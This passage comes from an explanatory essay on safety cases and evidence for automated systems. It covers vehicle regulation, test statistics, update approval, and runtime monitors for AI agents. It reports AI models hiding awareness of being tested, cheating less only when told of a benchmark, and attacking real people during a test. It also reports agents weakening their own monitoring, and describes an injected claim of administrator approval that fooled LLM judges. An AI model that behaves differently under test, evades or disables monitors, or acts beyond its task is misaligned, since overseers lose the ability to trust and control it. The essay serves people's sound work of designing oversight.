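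No. 185 does not appear to be in force yet. An official of the responsible UN working party told the news agency AFP that he expected it to take effect in January 2027, although UN News (2026) had reported a wait of about a month. Details are still under discussion, and the provisions on safety cases are on the agenda for a working group meeting in The Hague on December 7–11, according to the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs.

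Under No. 185, an authority approves a vehicle type with regard to its automated driving system. The maker must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft global rules set no single performance figure for this. According to UN session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely less on fixed tests with pass marks than on the maker's safety management, its safety case, and monitoring and reporting in service. The authority therefore assesses the maker's safety argument and organization as well as the vehicle.

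Relying on a safety case suits a technology that no fixed set of tests could cover, but it leaves much to each authority's judgment. Two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same safety case, and under the 1958 agreement a maker needs only one to accept it. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether the rules on authorities' competencies also apply to countries that receive vehicles approved elsewhere. The UK representative said they apply only to the authority that grants the approval. UN experts are preparing guidance to make decisions more consistent, but it was still a draft this spring, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

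China has published a mandatory standard that applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. The EU has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022.

### A safety case for a frontier AI model

Developers of the most capable AI models have begun to write safety cases too. In 2025, Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, set out the argument and tried to break it. In outline, it runs:

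1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning an understanding of what it is and the circumstances it is in.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. It therefore cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. DeepMind supported the premise about Gemini by testing the model on tasks meant to stand in for the dangerous abilities. The reviewers thought the results moderately supported the claim that the model performs poorly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks the abilities in real use. DeepMind also had no proof that the model was not deliberately underperforming.

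The weakest step is probably the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight prevents all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. The reviewers found only a short paragraph supporting this claim, and they called its argument an intuitive analogy.

Two incidents show that a change can cause serious damage without stealth if someone has access to a system in which one bad change can spread. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million.

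These examples weaken the argument but don't quite refute it. Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. Both incidents were also accidents, and a model that intended harm would still have to get its change past any existing checks. But the CrowdStrike incident shows that those checks can be weak enough to let through a single ordinary-looking error. A schemer might therefore need some stealth, but less than the most skilled humans have.

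The scope of the case was also unclear. The reviewers could not tell whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it purely as research. The case also covers little future change, because developers are working to improve situational awareness, which makes a product more useful. The reviewers wanted a statement of what observed behavior would invalidate the case.

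Feakins and colleagues make a broader criticism of safety cases for frontier AI. They say developers tend to argue that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong with it, whereas an aircraft maker argues from the decisions it made throughout the design and uses tests as only part of the evidence.

Companies that build on these models have a further difficulty. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagined a robot maker that wants an AI agent to write code for its products. They started from DeepMind's safety case but had to withdraw its reasoning about human oversight. They also questioned the plan to shut down an agent caught scheming, because that would not remove the agent's code from robots already in use. A safety case from the model's developer would help the robot maker,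 but they found that developers do not currently provide one.

### The Nimrod and confirmation bias

The people who write a safety case usually want the product approved, so they may look for evidence that it is safe and overlook evidence that it is not. The best-known example is the safety case that BAE Systems, the manufacturer, prepared with the Ministry of Defence for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft. A few years later, in September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in flight, and all 14 people on board died.

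A public inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave reported in 2009 that this safety case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft. He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards it identified "open" and another 30% "unclassified".

The Nimrod accident shows that a long, official-looking document can hide unfinished work, though one accident can't show how often safety cases fail or whether the aircraft would have been safer without one. AI may make unfinished work easier to hide. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues warn that AI-generated safety documents can appear coherent even if nobody responsible for the decision understands the system.

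The usual remedy is independent challenge, but the inquiry found that the Nimrod case's independent adviser, the defense company QinetiQ, had endorsed the work without reading BAE Systems' reports. DeepMind's outside reviewers instead set out to show that the model was not safe to deploy. They wrote "counter-cases", structured arguments against the most important parts of DeepMind's argument. They recommend that reviewers analyze the risks for themselves before reading the developer's analysis.

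Another remedy is to make the writers list the defeaters and answer each one. The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that Rushby developed with Robin Bloomfield, one of the review team. Under this method, a case is complete only when no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Listing the defeaters is not enough to meet this standard. DeepMind listed several, called them important, and said its case would hold for the near future, but it did not estimate the risks or explain why they were acceptable.

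An explicit list of defeaters would have made the Nimrod's open hazards harder to overlook, but only for someone who read it and had the power to refuse to sign. DeepMind's reviewers did not have that power. The six of them spent about four person-months on a single round of review, had little contact with the company, and saw only what it had published.

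## How much evidence an envelope needs

Most claims in a safety case rest on tests, but an envelope contains far more cases than anyone can test. A maker can support a claim about the whole envelope by proving it, checking every case, testing a sample, or testing each new version as it arrives.

### Proof, exhaustive checks, samples and retests

A proof covers the most cases for the least work. The stopping-distance formula for the braking monitor takes a few lines of algebra and covers every speed and command. But engineers have to support its assumption about the brakes by testing a sample of brakes on a sample of roads, so a proof usually still depends on sampling.

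Checking every case needs no theory, but it works only for small sets. A device maker with three optional changes can test all seven modified devices. If customers can switch each of an agent's 20 tools on or off, there are just over a million configurations. With all 20 tools on, a ten-step task allows about ten trillion sequences of tool calls, without counting variations in what the agent writes in each call. Designers can sometimes shrink the set. An agent with three tools, four steps and no free text has only 81 sequences, and a tester could run them all in an afternoon.

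Sampling works for a set of any size, but it can show only that the share of failures is probably below some figure, not that every case is safe.

Under a change control plan, each version is retested against preset acceptance criteria. Each test usually covers only a sample of cases, so a long series of tests gives bad versions many chances to pass.

### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of its tasks, and testers give it n tasks chosen independently from those it will meet in use. It handles any one task correctly with probability 1 − p, so it handles all n correctly with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If it does, the testers can rule out any value of p that would have made such a clean run very unlikely. By convention, "very unlikely" means less than 5%. The largest p they can't rule out is the 95% upper limit, which satisfies

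(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death has ruled out only death rates above about 3%.

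To show that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 47,000 in total. To show that a system meets aviation's standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, they would need three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of flying for one aircraft.

Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high, because an agent that handles a million tasks a day could fail 100 times a day.

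In *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) criticize the common mistake of treating three as a reasonable upper limit on the number of future failures. If a system passes 10,000 trials and its true failure rate is at the limit of 3 in 10,000, the next 10,000 tasks will produce three failures on average, and more than three about 35% of the time.

The rule also leaves out what the testers already knew. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a statement of how plausible each failure rate was before the tests, and updates it with the results. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2022) favors priors that use real information, partly because priors meant to express ignorance can give different results. After the same n tests without a failure, two standard priors of this kind give upper limits of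 about 3/n and 1.9/n.

Winkler and colleagues also warn that using the upper limit as a cautious estimate can lead to worse decisions later. Suppose an operator could replace a monitor that fails 0.5% of the time with a new one that has passed all 300 of its trials. The upper limit on the new monitor's failure rate is 1%, so a cautious operator would keep the old one. But if every failure rate was equally plausible before the trials, the best estimate for the new monitor is about 0.33%, which makes it the better choice.

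The previous version's record is the obvious prior information for an updated system. If an authority counted that record as 20,000 clean trials, the maker would need only 10,000 more to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. But the figure of 20,000 is hard to justify. A small retraining on similar data might deserve that much credit, while adding a new tool could cause kinds of failure that were not possible in the old version.

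### The assumptions that adaptation breaks

The 3/n limit assumes that the system stays the same, that the trials are independent, and that test conditions match the conditions of use, but adaptation can make all three assumptions false.

Strictly, the count of clean trials returns to zero with each new version, so a maker that releases monthly would need 30,000 new trials a month to keep supporting a failure rate limit of 1 in 10,000. Ten versions with 3,000 clean trials each do support that limit for the average version, but the limit for any single version, including the one now in use, is only 1 in 1,000.

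**Trials are often less independent than they look.** A tester might write 1,000 scenarios and reword each one 30 times to get 30,000 trials. If the agent handles every rewording of a scenario the same way, the test has the strength of only 1,000 trials, and the limit is 3 in 1,000. Memory creates a harder problem, because what an agent stores in one trial can affect the next. Wiping the memory between trials removes this dependence, but then nobody has tested the agent with the full memory it will have in use.

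A product's failure rate can rise without any change to the product if the mix of tasks changes. Suppose 1% of the test tasks involve foreign invoices. A clean run of 30,000 tasks then contains only 300 of them, enough to rule out a failure rate above 1% on foreign invoices. If the customer expands abroad and the share of foreign invoices rises to 10%, those invoices alone could cause failures in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, ten times the overall rate the maker thought it had ruled out. Detecting such drift requires monitoring the product in use.

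More of the original evidence therefore still applies to a frozen model with no memory than to an agent that learns or remembers. Some of the evidence for a frozen model still stops applying when its users or their tasks change.

### How small losses add up

Suppose a diagnostic program starts with a sensitivity of 90%, and the rule is that each update may be up to 2 points worse than the version before it. The maker releases five updates, each 1.9 points worse than the last:

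| Version | True sensitivity | Loss from previous version | Loss from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.0% | – | – |
| Update 1 | 88.1% | 1.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Update 2 | 86.2% | 1.9 points | 3.8 points |
| Update 3 | 84.3% | 1.9 points | 5.7 points |
| Update 4 | 82.4% | 1.9 points | 7.6 points |
| Update 5 | 80.5% | 1.9 points | 9.5 points |

Every update meets the rule, but the program now misses 19.5% of cases instead of 10%. If each update also had to stay within 2 points of the original, the program would have to catch at least 88% of cases however many updates the maker released, and update 2 would fail.

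Drug researchers call this gradual decline "bio-creep". It can happen when companies test each new drug only against the latest accepted one. A slightly worse drug can be accepted and then become the comparison for the next trial. The problem is more pressing for software because makers can propose updates much faster than companies can develop drugs.

The table shows a worst case. A strict statistical test would rarely pass a version that is really 1.9 points worse, because showing that the loss is under 2 points would take a very large sample. But smaller losses pass more easily, and they also add up.

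In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated what happens under different approval policies when a maker keeps proposing new versions of a program that gives yes-or-no diagnoses. An update was acceptable if neither sensitivity nor specificity was more than 5 points worse and at least one was better. They ran each simulation 50 times and averaged the results.

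Feng and colleagues designed one simulation to cause bio-creep over 200 rounds. Each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one of two measures and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. Each update looks like a fair trade, but two in a row leave both measures 1.25 points lower. In a second simulation, which they considered more realistic, the proposals improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement, for 100 rounds in all.

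| Policy | Final sensitivity, steady decline | Final sensitivity, ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original only | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

In the first simulation, comparing each update only with the last approved version let through about nine updates and lowered sensitivity by more than 7 points. Comparing only with the original prevented that decline, but in the second simulation it let the program lose much of what it had gained, because a version could be far worse than its predecessor and still outperform the weak original. Comparing with every approved version worked well in both simulations.

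The FDA's recommendation to compare each version with both the previous one and the original falls between these policies. It limits the total loss relative to the original, but it doesn't fully protect later gains. A program that had improved from 90% to 95% could slip back to about 88% in small steps, passing both comparisons each time. If each new version were compared with every approved version, the program could not fall below 93%.

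The policy in the last row of the table also limits how often bad versions pass by chance, allowing an expected 0.2 bad approvals in any window of 15 rounds. Each test uses part of that allowance, which becomes available again when the test leaves the window. Without a limited window, the allowance would eventually run out and approvals would almost stop.

This caution delays good updates. Feng and colleagues simulated a maker whose proposals were each 4 points better than the last approved version. Average sensitivity over the run was 75.3% under this policy and 79.0% when every update was approved automatically. For a disease that kills quickly, that delay could matter as much as an occasional bad update.

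The results also depend on patients staying much the same. In another simulation, conditions changed so much that worse versions sometimes looked better. The policy then averaged 68.7% sensitivity, while leaving the original unchanged would have given 71.2%. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) describes approval rules designed for data that shift over time.

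Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between. That seems sensible even when the patient population doesn't change, since no automatic policy they tried could limit errors indefinitely without losing much of the benefit of updating.

China's device regulator, the National Medical Products Administration, already compares retrained models with a fixed baseline. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, a model retrained on new data needs a new submission if its performance differs statistically significantly from that of the last registered version. This prevents a maker from resetting the baseline with each small update, but it gives the maker an incentive to run small tests. Suppose the old version finds 90 of 100 cases and the new one finds 84 of another 100.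 With so few patients, a six-point difference is not statistically significant, so the change would count as minor. Under a non-inferiority test, the maker would have to show that the loss is small, which is harder with fewer patients.

### The cost of reusing one test set

Reusing the same patients, as Fibresolve's developers did, is the cheapest way to compare versions. After a few rounds of reuse, though, the test set is no longer a fair sample.

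Suppose a maker tests 20 versions on the same 400 patients with a disease, and every version has a true sensitivity of 85%. If the versions make unrelated errors, the best of the 20 will score about 88% on average by chance alone. The maker releases that version and reports a gain of 3 points, although its true sensitivity is still 85%.

Reusing a test set becomes a bigger problem if the developer learns from each result. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) explains that a developer who repeatedly adjusts a model after seeing its scores can pick up features of that particular test set. A team that keeps the changes that raised the score and drops the others is fitting its model to the test, even if no one on the team has seen the test cases.

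One remedy is to tell the developer only whether each version passed. Each round then has two possible results, and the possible histories form a branching tree. A statistician can make the pass mark strict enough to allow for every branch. For 20 updates, the tree has about a million points at which a test might take place. A simple correction for all of them needs a test set about six times as large as a single test would, for the same chance of approving a good update. That is a lot of data, but much less than 20 new test sets would require.

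The 2022 paper further reduces the evidence needed. Successive versions usually share most of their training data and tend to fail on the same cases, so testing several gives less chance of a lucky pass than if their results were independent. The paper's procedures account for this overlap and can therefore use a less strict pass mark.

These corrections protect against learning from the test set, but they can't make old cases represent new patients, so a maker that reuses its test set for years will still need fresh cases from time to time.

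### When a model may recognize a test

A mammography program cannot detect whether a scan comes from a test or a patient, but advanced AI agents often consider that they may be in a test. This threatens the assumption that test conditions match those of use.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models before release. In December 2026 it reported on a test of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. The model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of cases, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents these findings as part of a wider weakening of the properties that let people oversee AI systems. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor,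 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of those properties are weakening faster than the institute expected.

A model can also recognize a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Anthropic has also acknowledged that Claude Mythos 5's awareness of evaluation is "not always verbalized". Testers therefore can't solve the problem by discarding runs in which a model mentions a test.

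Apollo Research (2026), a company that evaluates AI models, warns that a model able to deceive might behave well in tests and differently once in use. Suppose an agent passes 30,000 trials but in 96% of them considers that it may be under test. If that thought makes it more careful, only the other 1,200 trials provide much evidence about its ordinary behavior. By the rule of three, the upper limit on its failure rate in ordinary use is then 1 in 400 instead of 1 in 10,000. If the thought makes no difference, all 30,000 trials count.

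The 96% figure doesn't show which of these is true. A model may raise the possibility of a test and dismiss it, or believe it is being tested and act as it would anyway. The important question for approval is how much the belief changes the model's behavior, and the evidence on that is mixed.

In one experiment, telling a model that it was in a benchmark changed its behavior a lot. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. The same line barely affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers only one environment, but an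 approval based on the 7% figure would have greatly underestimated how often Fable 5.2 cheated without that line.

OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. A model that misunderstands the purpose of a test may fail it for reasons that wouldn't arise in real work.

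*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic measured something closer to an effect on behavior. Investigators examined Mythos 5.2's internal processing during automated audits, and an AI judge scored what they found. In 43% of the transcripts, the judge concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

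Bad behavior in a test is still evidence when the model thought the situation was artificial. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior in tests as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

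A failure in testing proves that the agent can behave badly in some circumstances, though it may fail more or less often in use. A series of tests without failures supports the 3/n limit only if the agent behaves much the same when it has no reason to suspect a test. A maker can check this by running the same tasks with and without signs of a test, and by comparing test results with decisions in real use, as OpenAI has begun to do.

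Until makers can show that the difference is small, an authority has good reason to give more weight to limits that don't depend on the agent's behavior. The braking monitor's proof, for example, holds whether or not the controller can recognize a test.

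## What a runtime monitor can and cannot enforce on an AI agent

The braking monitor's proof relies on a measurable state, a model of what each action will do, a boundary that someone can write down, time to intervene, and a safe fallback. Any of these may be missing when an agent works through software tools.

A shop might use an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent reads customers' messages, looks up their orders, issues refunds and writes replies. A monitor between the agent and its tools either passes on or blocks each tool call the agent proposes.

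### What the monitor can measure and predict

Some facts relevant to a refund are easy to measure. The order database shows what a customer bought, and the payment system shows what the shop has already refunded. But nothing shows whether the kettle arrived broken or what the customer understood from the last email. Measurement is easiest in a sandbox, a computer environment where the agent can work without touching the real one, because the monitor can read every file there.

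Even a simple payment can have an uncertain outcome. If the connection drops after an agent requests a refund but before the result comes back, retrying could pay the customer twice, and moving on could leave the customer unpaid. Zhong and Zhu (2026) point out in *AI Harness* that an acknowledgment from a tool does not prove that the action took effect.

Zhong and Zhu tested this by having a language model make a series of updates that each had to go to the right backend system, with 428 runs under each of several setups. With full information, the software around the model completed and verified every task. When they hid the correct backend, the software broke no rules but finished nothing, because waiting was the only step that was safe in every possible case. When they removed the check on effects, it finished 410 tasks but could not certify any of them.

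The monitor also has to predict what a call will do. This is easy for a narrow tool. A refund call that names an order and an amount, for example, either refunds that amount or fails. Prediction is much harder for a general tool, such as one that runs code, because a few lines of code can do almost anything and the result may depend on files and servers that the monitor has never examined. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, warn that even a database command beginning with SELECT, the standard word for reading data, may not be read-only, because it can call functions that do more than read.

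A monitor can run an agent's code in a sandboxed copy of the system instead of predicting what the code will do. It compares the files before and after, and applies the changes to the real system only if they are acceptable. This doesn't work for an email to a customer, because the sandbox can't reproduce the email's effect on the customer.

### From a cap on each refund to a cap on the total

Suppose the shop caps each refund at $100 and the monitor checks every call against the cap. If the agent misunderstands its task or a dishonest customer manipulates it, the agent can still issue 60 refunds of $100 each. The monitor approves all 60, and the shop loses $6,000.

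A rule on the running total fixes this. Let s be the amount the agent has already refunded to this customer today, v the refund it now proposes, and c the daily limit. The monitor approves the call only if

s + v ≤ c.

If an agent may refund each customer at most $300 a day, three refunds of $100 go through and the fourth does not. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a mathematical study of monitors for agents, uses a similar rule as an example of one that a monitor can enforce exactly. The monitor needs only each customer's refund total for the day and a trusted clock.

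The monitor must update the customer's refund total in the same step in which it approves a payment. Otherwise, two copies of the agent could each read a total of $200 and each pay $100, leaving the customer with $400. The agent could also pay $300 to each of 20 accounts, which again comes to $6,000, so the shop needs a second cap on all refunds together. Even then, the monitor can only limit the loss, not prevent it, because it cannot determine whether anyone deserved the money.

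The problem also arises where no money is involved. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) shows that actions that each pass their own check can together break a rule about the whole task. In one experiment, an agent exceeded the user's consent in 22 of 60 runs, although every step passed its own check. A guard that checked the steps in combination eliminated these failures.

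A rule on payment amounts cannot catch a misleading promise. If the agent writes to a customer that the shop will refund the whole order and add $500 for the trouble, no money has moved yet, so the running total is still zero and the monitor has nothing to block. The shop must then honor the promise or break it. A filter that blocks dollar amounts in replies would catch this message, but it would miss a promise that the customer "won't be out of pocket", and it would block honest replies that mention a price. Whether a message is misleading depends on its meaning in context, and nobody has an exact test for that.

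The shop could have a second language model judge every reply, but the judge would make mistakes. Suppose one reply in 100 contains a misleading promise and the judge misses 5% of those. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one such promise gets through in 1,000 replies is

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.05)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

That may be good enough for a shop, but it is a different kind of claim from the one about the running total, and an authority would need a different kind of evidence for it.

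Exact rules can be hard to get right too. *Tether* (2026) describes a system that checks agents' actions against formal policies. The policy in its experiments had 24 rules, including 7 just for protecting secrets, plus numerous allowlists and exemptions. The paper calls writing such policies tedious and error-prone, and proposes proving separately that a policy can never lead to a stated bad outcome. How much software can help check a policy depends on the language its rules are written in. There is a method for determining whether a set of simple caps and quotas will ever block anything, but Ray proves that no general method can do this if the rules can use two counters that go down as well as up.

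### Violations that show at a definite point

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program and halt it before a violation. He showed that if a run breaks such a rule, there must be a point, after finitely many steps, from which every possible continuation also breaks it. Computer scientists call these rules safety properties, using "safety" in the narrow sense that "nothing bad ever happens".

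One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file. Until that happens, it lets every message through, and afterwards it halts the program at the first attempt to send one. The running total works the same way, except that the monitor stores a number.

"Every customer eventually gets a reply" is not a safety property, because no delay, however long, rules out a later reply. A runtime monitor cannot enforce this rule by halting the agent, since the agent would then be unable to reply.

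A deadline lets a monitor detect the violation, but a monitor that can only halt the agent still can't prevent it. If the agent has to pay a promised refund within 24 hours, the violation happens when the 24 hours run out, and the monitor can't keep time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) extended Schneider's theory by separating the actions a monitor can control from the events it can only observe. A monitor can enforce a waiting period after a failed login because it can block further logins, but it can't guarantee that a delivery follows a request in time.

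Schneider's result also means that a monitor cannot enforce rules that compare one run with another. Suppose the shop forbids the agent to let a customer's address influence a refund. Two customers make the same complaint about a broken kettle, and the agent refunds one but asks the other for a photograph. Either response would be reasonable by itself, and any violation would lie in the difference between them.

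Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor which examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm catches no violations of this kind. Each run complies with the rule on its own, so flagging it would be a false alarm. In their tests, nine language models acting as judges approved the separate actions almost every time, but flagged the problem when they saw both runs together.

The shop could rerun each request with only the address changed and compare the results. Because an agent's choices are partly random, the shop would need many pairs to distinguish bias from chance. Hiding the address from the agent would be simpler, if the agent can do its job without it.

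### Holding an action back

A monitor with more powers can enforce more rules. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert their own.

Suppose the shop requires a written reason for every refund, and the agent usually writes it just after paying. A monitor that can only halt the agent has to decide at the moment of payment. Blocking the payment would stop proper refunds, but allowing it could result in a refund with no written reason. An editing monitor can instead hold the payment, report to the agent that it went through, and release it when the agent writes the reason. If the agent never writes one, the monitor never releases the payment. Databases handle transactions in much the same way.

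Ligatti and colleagues call this kind of rule a renewal property. A run may fail to comply for a while, as long as it keeps returning to points at which everything so far complies. An endless run obeys the rule if and only if it passes through infinitely many such points. Every safety property is also a renewal property, so these monitors can enforce everything that Schneider's can.

A monitor can hold back an action and decide on it later only if nothing outside the monitor's control has to respond to the action first. As Ligatti and colleagues note, a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide that the program should not have sent it.

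Ray finds the same limit for agents whose tool calls take effect at once and can't be taken back. For these agents, no monitor can enforce "a confirmation eventually follows every payment" without interfering with some runs that would have complied. Altering calls, for example by cutting a $150 refund to $100, may disrupt the agent less than blocking them, but it doesn't let the monitor enforce any additional rules.

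Holding a call back also takes time, which agents can often spare more easily than vehicles can. A refund request can usually wait an hour without harming anyone, but an agent that trades shares or defends a network under attack has much less time.

A monitor that checks actions only after they happen lacks this advantage. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Misalignment monitoring*, warns that an action may already be complete when the monitoring identifies a concern, and that stopping a request does not undo earlier actions. OpenAI also says the monitoring can miss problems, and advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions. After-the-fact monitoring is still useful because it might stop the refund agent at its tenth improper payment, but it can't keep the agent inside an envelope of actions.

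### When stopping is not safe

The simplest backup for an agent is to do nothing. This always works for safety properties, since blocking a call never adds a violation. Aircraft don't have such a backup because they can't just stop in the air.

Doing nothing is less safe when the agent has already done half of a task. Suppose a customer is waiting for a replacement kettle and asks for a refund instead. The agent cancels the replacement, and the monitor then blocks the refund because it would exceed the daily limit, leaving the customer with neither. Every call that went through was within the rules, but someone has to reinstate the replacement.

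*Revisable by Design* (2026) defines an action a as reversible if another action a⁻¹, done after a, returns the world to its earlier state. For an action to be reversible in practice, Waghmare and Sufi require that the system have a full record of the earlier state, that whoever is responsible for restoring that state be able to do so without help, and that nobody outside have seen the change or acted on it.

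An edit to a private file in a sandbox can meet all three conditions. Deleting the only copy of a file fails the first. A completed refund fails the second, because the shop can't withdraw the money from the customer's bank account. A sent message fails the third. The agent can send a correction, an example of what *Task-State Governance* (2026) calls a compensating action, but the customer may already have relied on the promise and bought another kettle.

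Restoring a backup can cause new harm. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a file to its state before an agent's edit, they also erased a paragraph that someone else had added since. Merging the versions preserved the later work if it was in a separate paragraph, but overlapping edits still needed a decision. Databases had the same problem, because removing a table that an agent had created also removed any rows a person had since added to it.

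Even deciding which actions are reversible takes judgment. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools for agents into five classes, from those that only read data (333 tools) to those with effects nobody can undo (115 tools). These labels are drafts, and Sufi has reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. The reviewed rating matched the draft for only 75 tools and was stricter for 67. An authority that let an agent take "reversible actions" freely would need to check which tools had been classified as reversible.

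Undo functions are also scarce in research on agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of systems with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works had any way to roll back changes.

### Keeping the monitor out of the agent's reach

A monitor in the payment path enforces the shop's $300 limit regardless of the model's input or reasoning. If the limit were only in the agent's instructions, it would hold only while the model followed them, and a customer's message might cause the model not to.

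According to Schneider, this works only if every relevant action reaches the monitor and the monitored program can't change the monitor's rules or memory. In the shop, the monitor should therefore hold the password for the payment system, so that the agent can pay only through the monitor. It should keep the running total in a database that the agent can't edit, and read the amounts from the payment system rather than from the agent's summary.

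Schneider notes that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and that a rule that restricts sending must cover all of them. If the refund agent can also issue gift cards, extend subscriptions or cancel invoices, a cap that counts only refunds doesn't limit those actions. Each new tool can add another such action, so someone has to review the monitor's rules whenever the agent's tools change.

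Separating the monitor from the system it checks matters more for agents than for most aviation controllers. A flight controller normally cannot rewrite its monitor's code, but an agent with wide access to a company's computers may be able to, and it could do so without any hostile aim. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened the company's own safety monitoring in the course of their work, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Once an agent can alter its monitor, safety depends on the agent again, and the main benefit of a Simplex design is lost.

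A language model that acts as a judge is only partly separate from the agent, even if it runs on another machine, because it has to read text that the agent or an outsider wrote. Ray added a short phrase claiming that an administrator had already approved the request. At a fixed threshold, this raised the miss rate for violations by 20 to 60 percentage points in 8 of the 11 judges tested. A running total does not have a comparable weakness because wording cannot change the sum.

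### Restoring the missing assumptions

If a monitor can't control what an agent does with its current tools, designers can give the agent narrower tools, make more of its actions reversible, and require a person to approve the rest.

In the shop, the agent could choose its replies from a list of approved sentences, one of which might state that a refund of a given amount is on its way. The monitor can then allow that sentence only after the payment system has confirmed a refund of the same amount to the same customer. This replaces a rule about the meaning of a message with one about the order of two actions, which is the kind Schneider's monitor can enforce.

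The shop could also wait 24 hours before paying each refund, so that it can cancel a mistaken one. Any reply in the agent's own words would go to an employee first. *Parallax* (2026) recommends a similar division for agents in general, in which the system saves enough information to undo changes within its own domain and a person approves irreversible actions outside it.

These measures restore most of what the monitor needs, but they make the agent less useful. A list of sentences doesn't give customers with unusual problems a helpful answer. Everyone waits a day longer for their money, and employees have to read the messages that the shop bought the agent to write.

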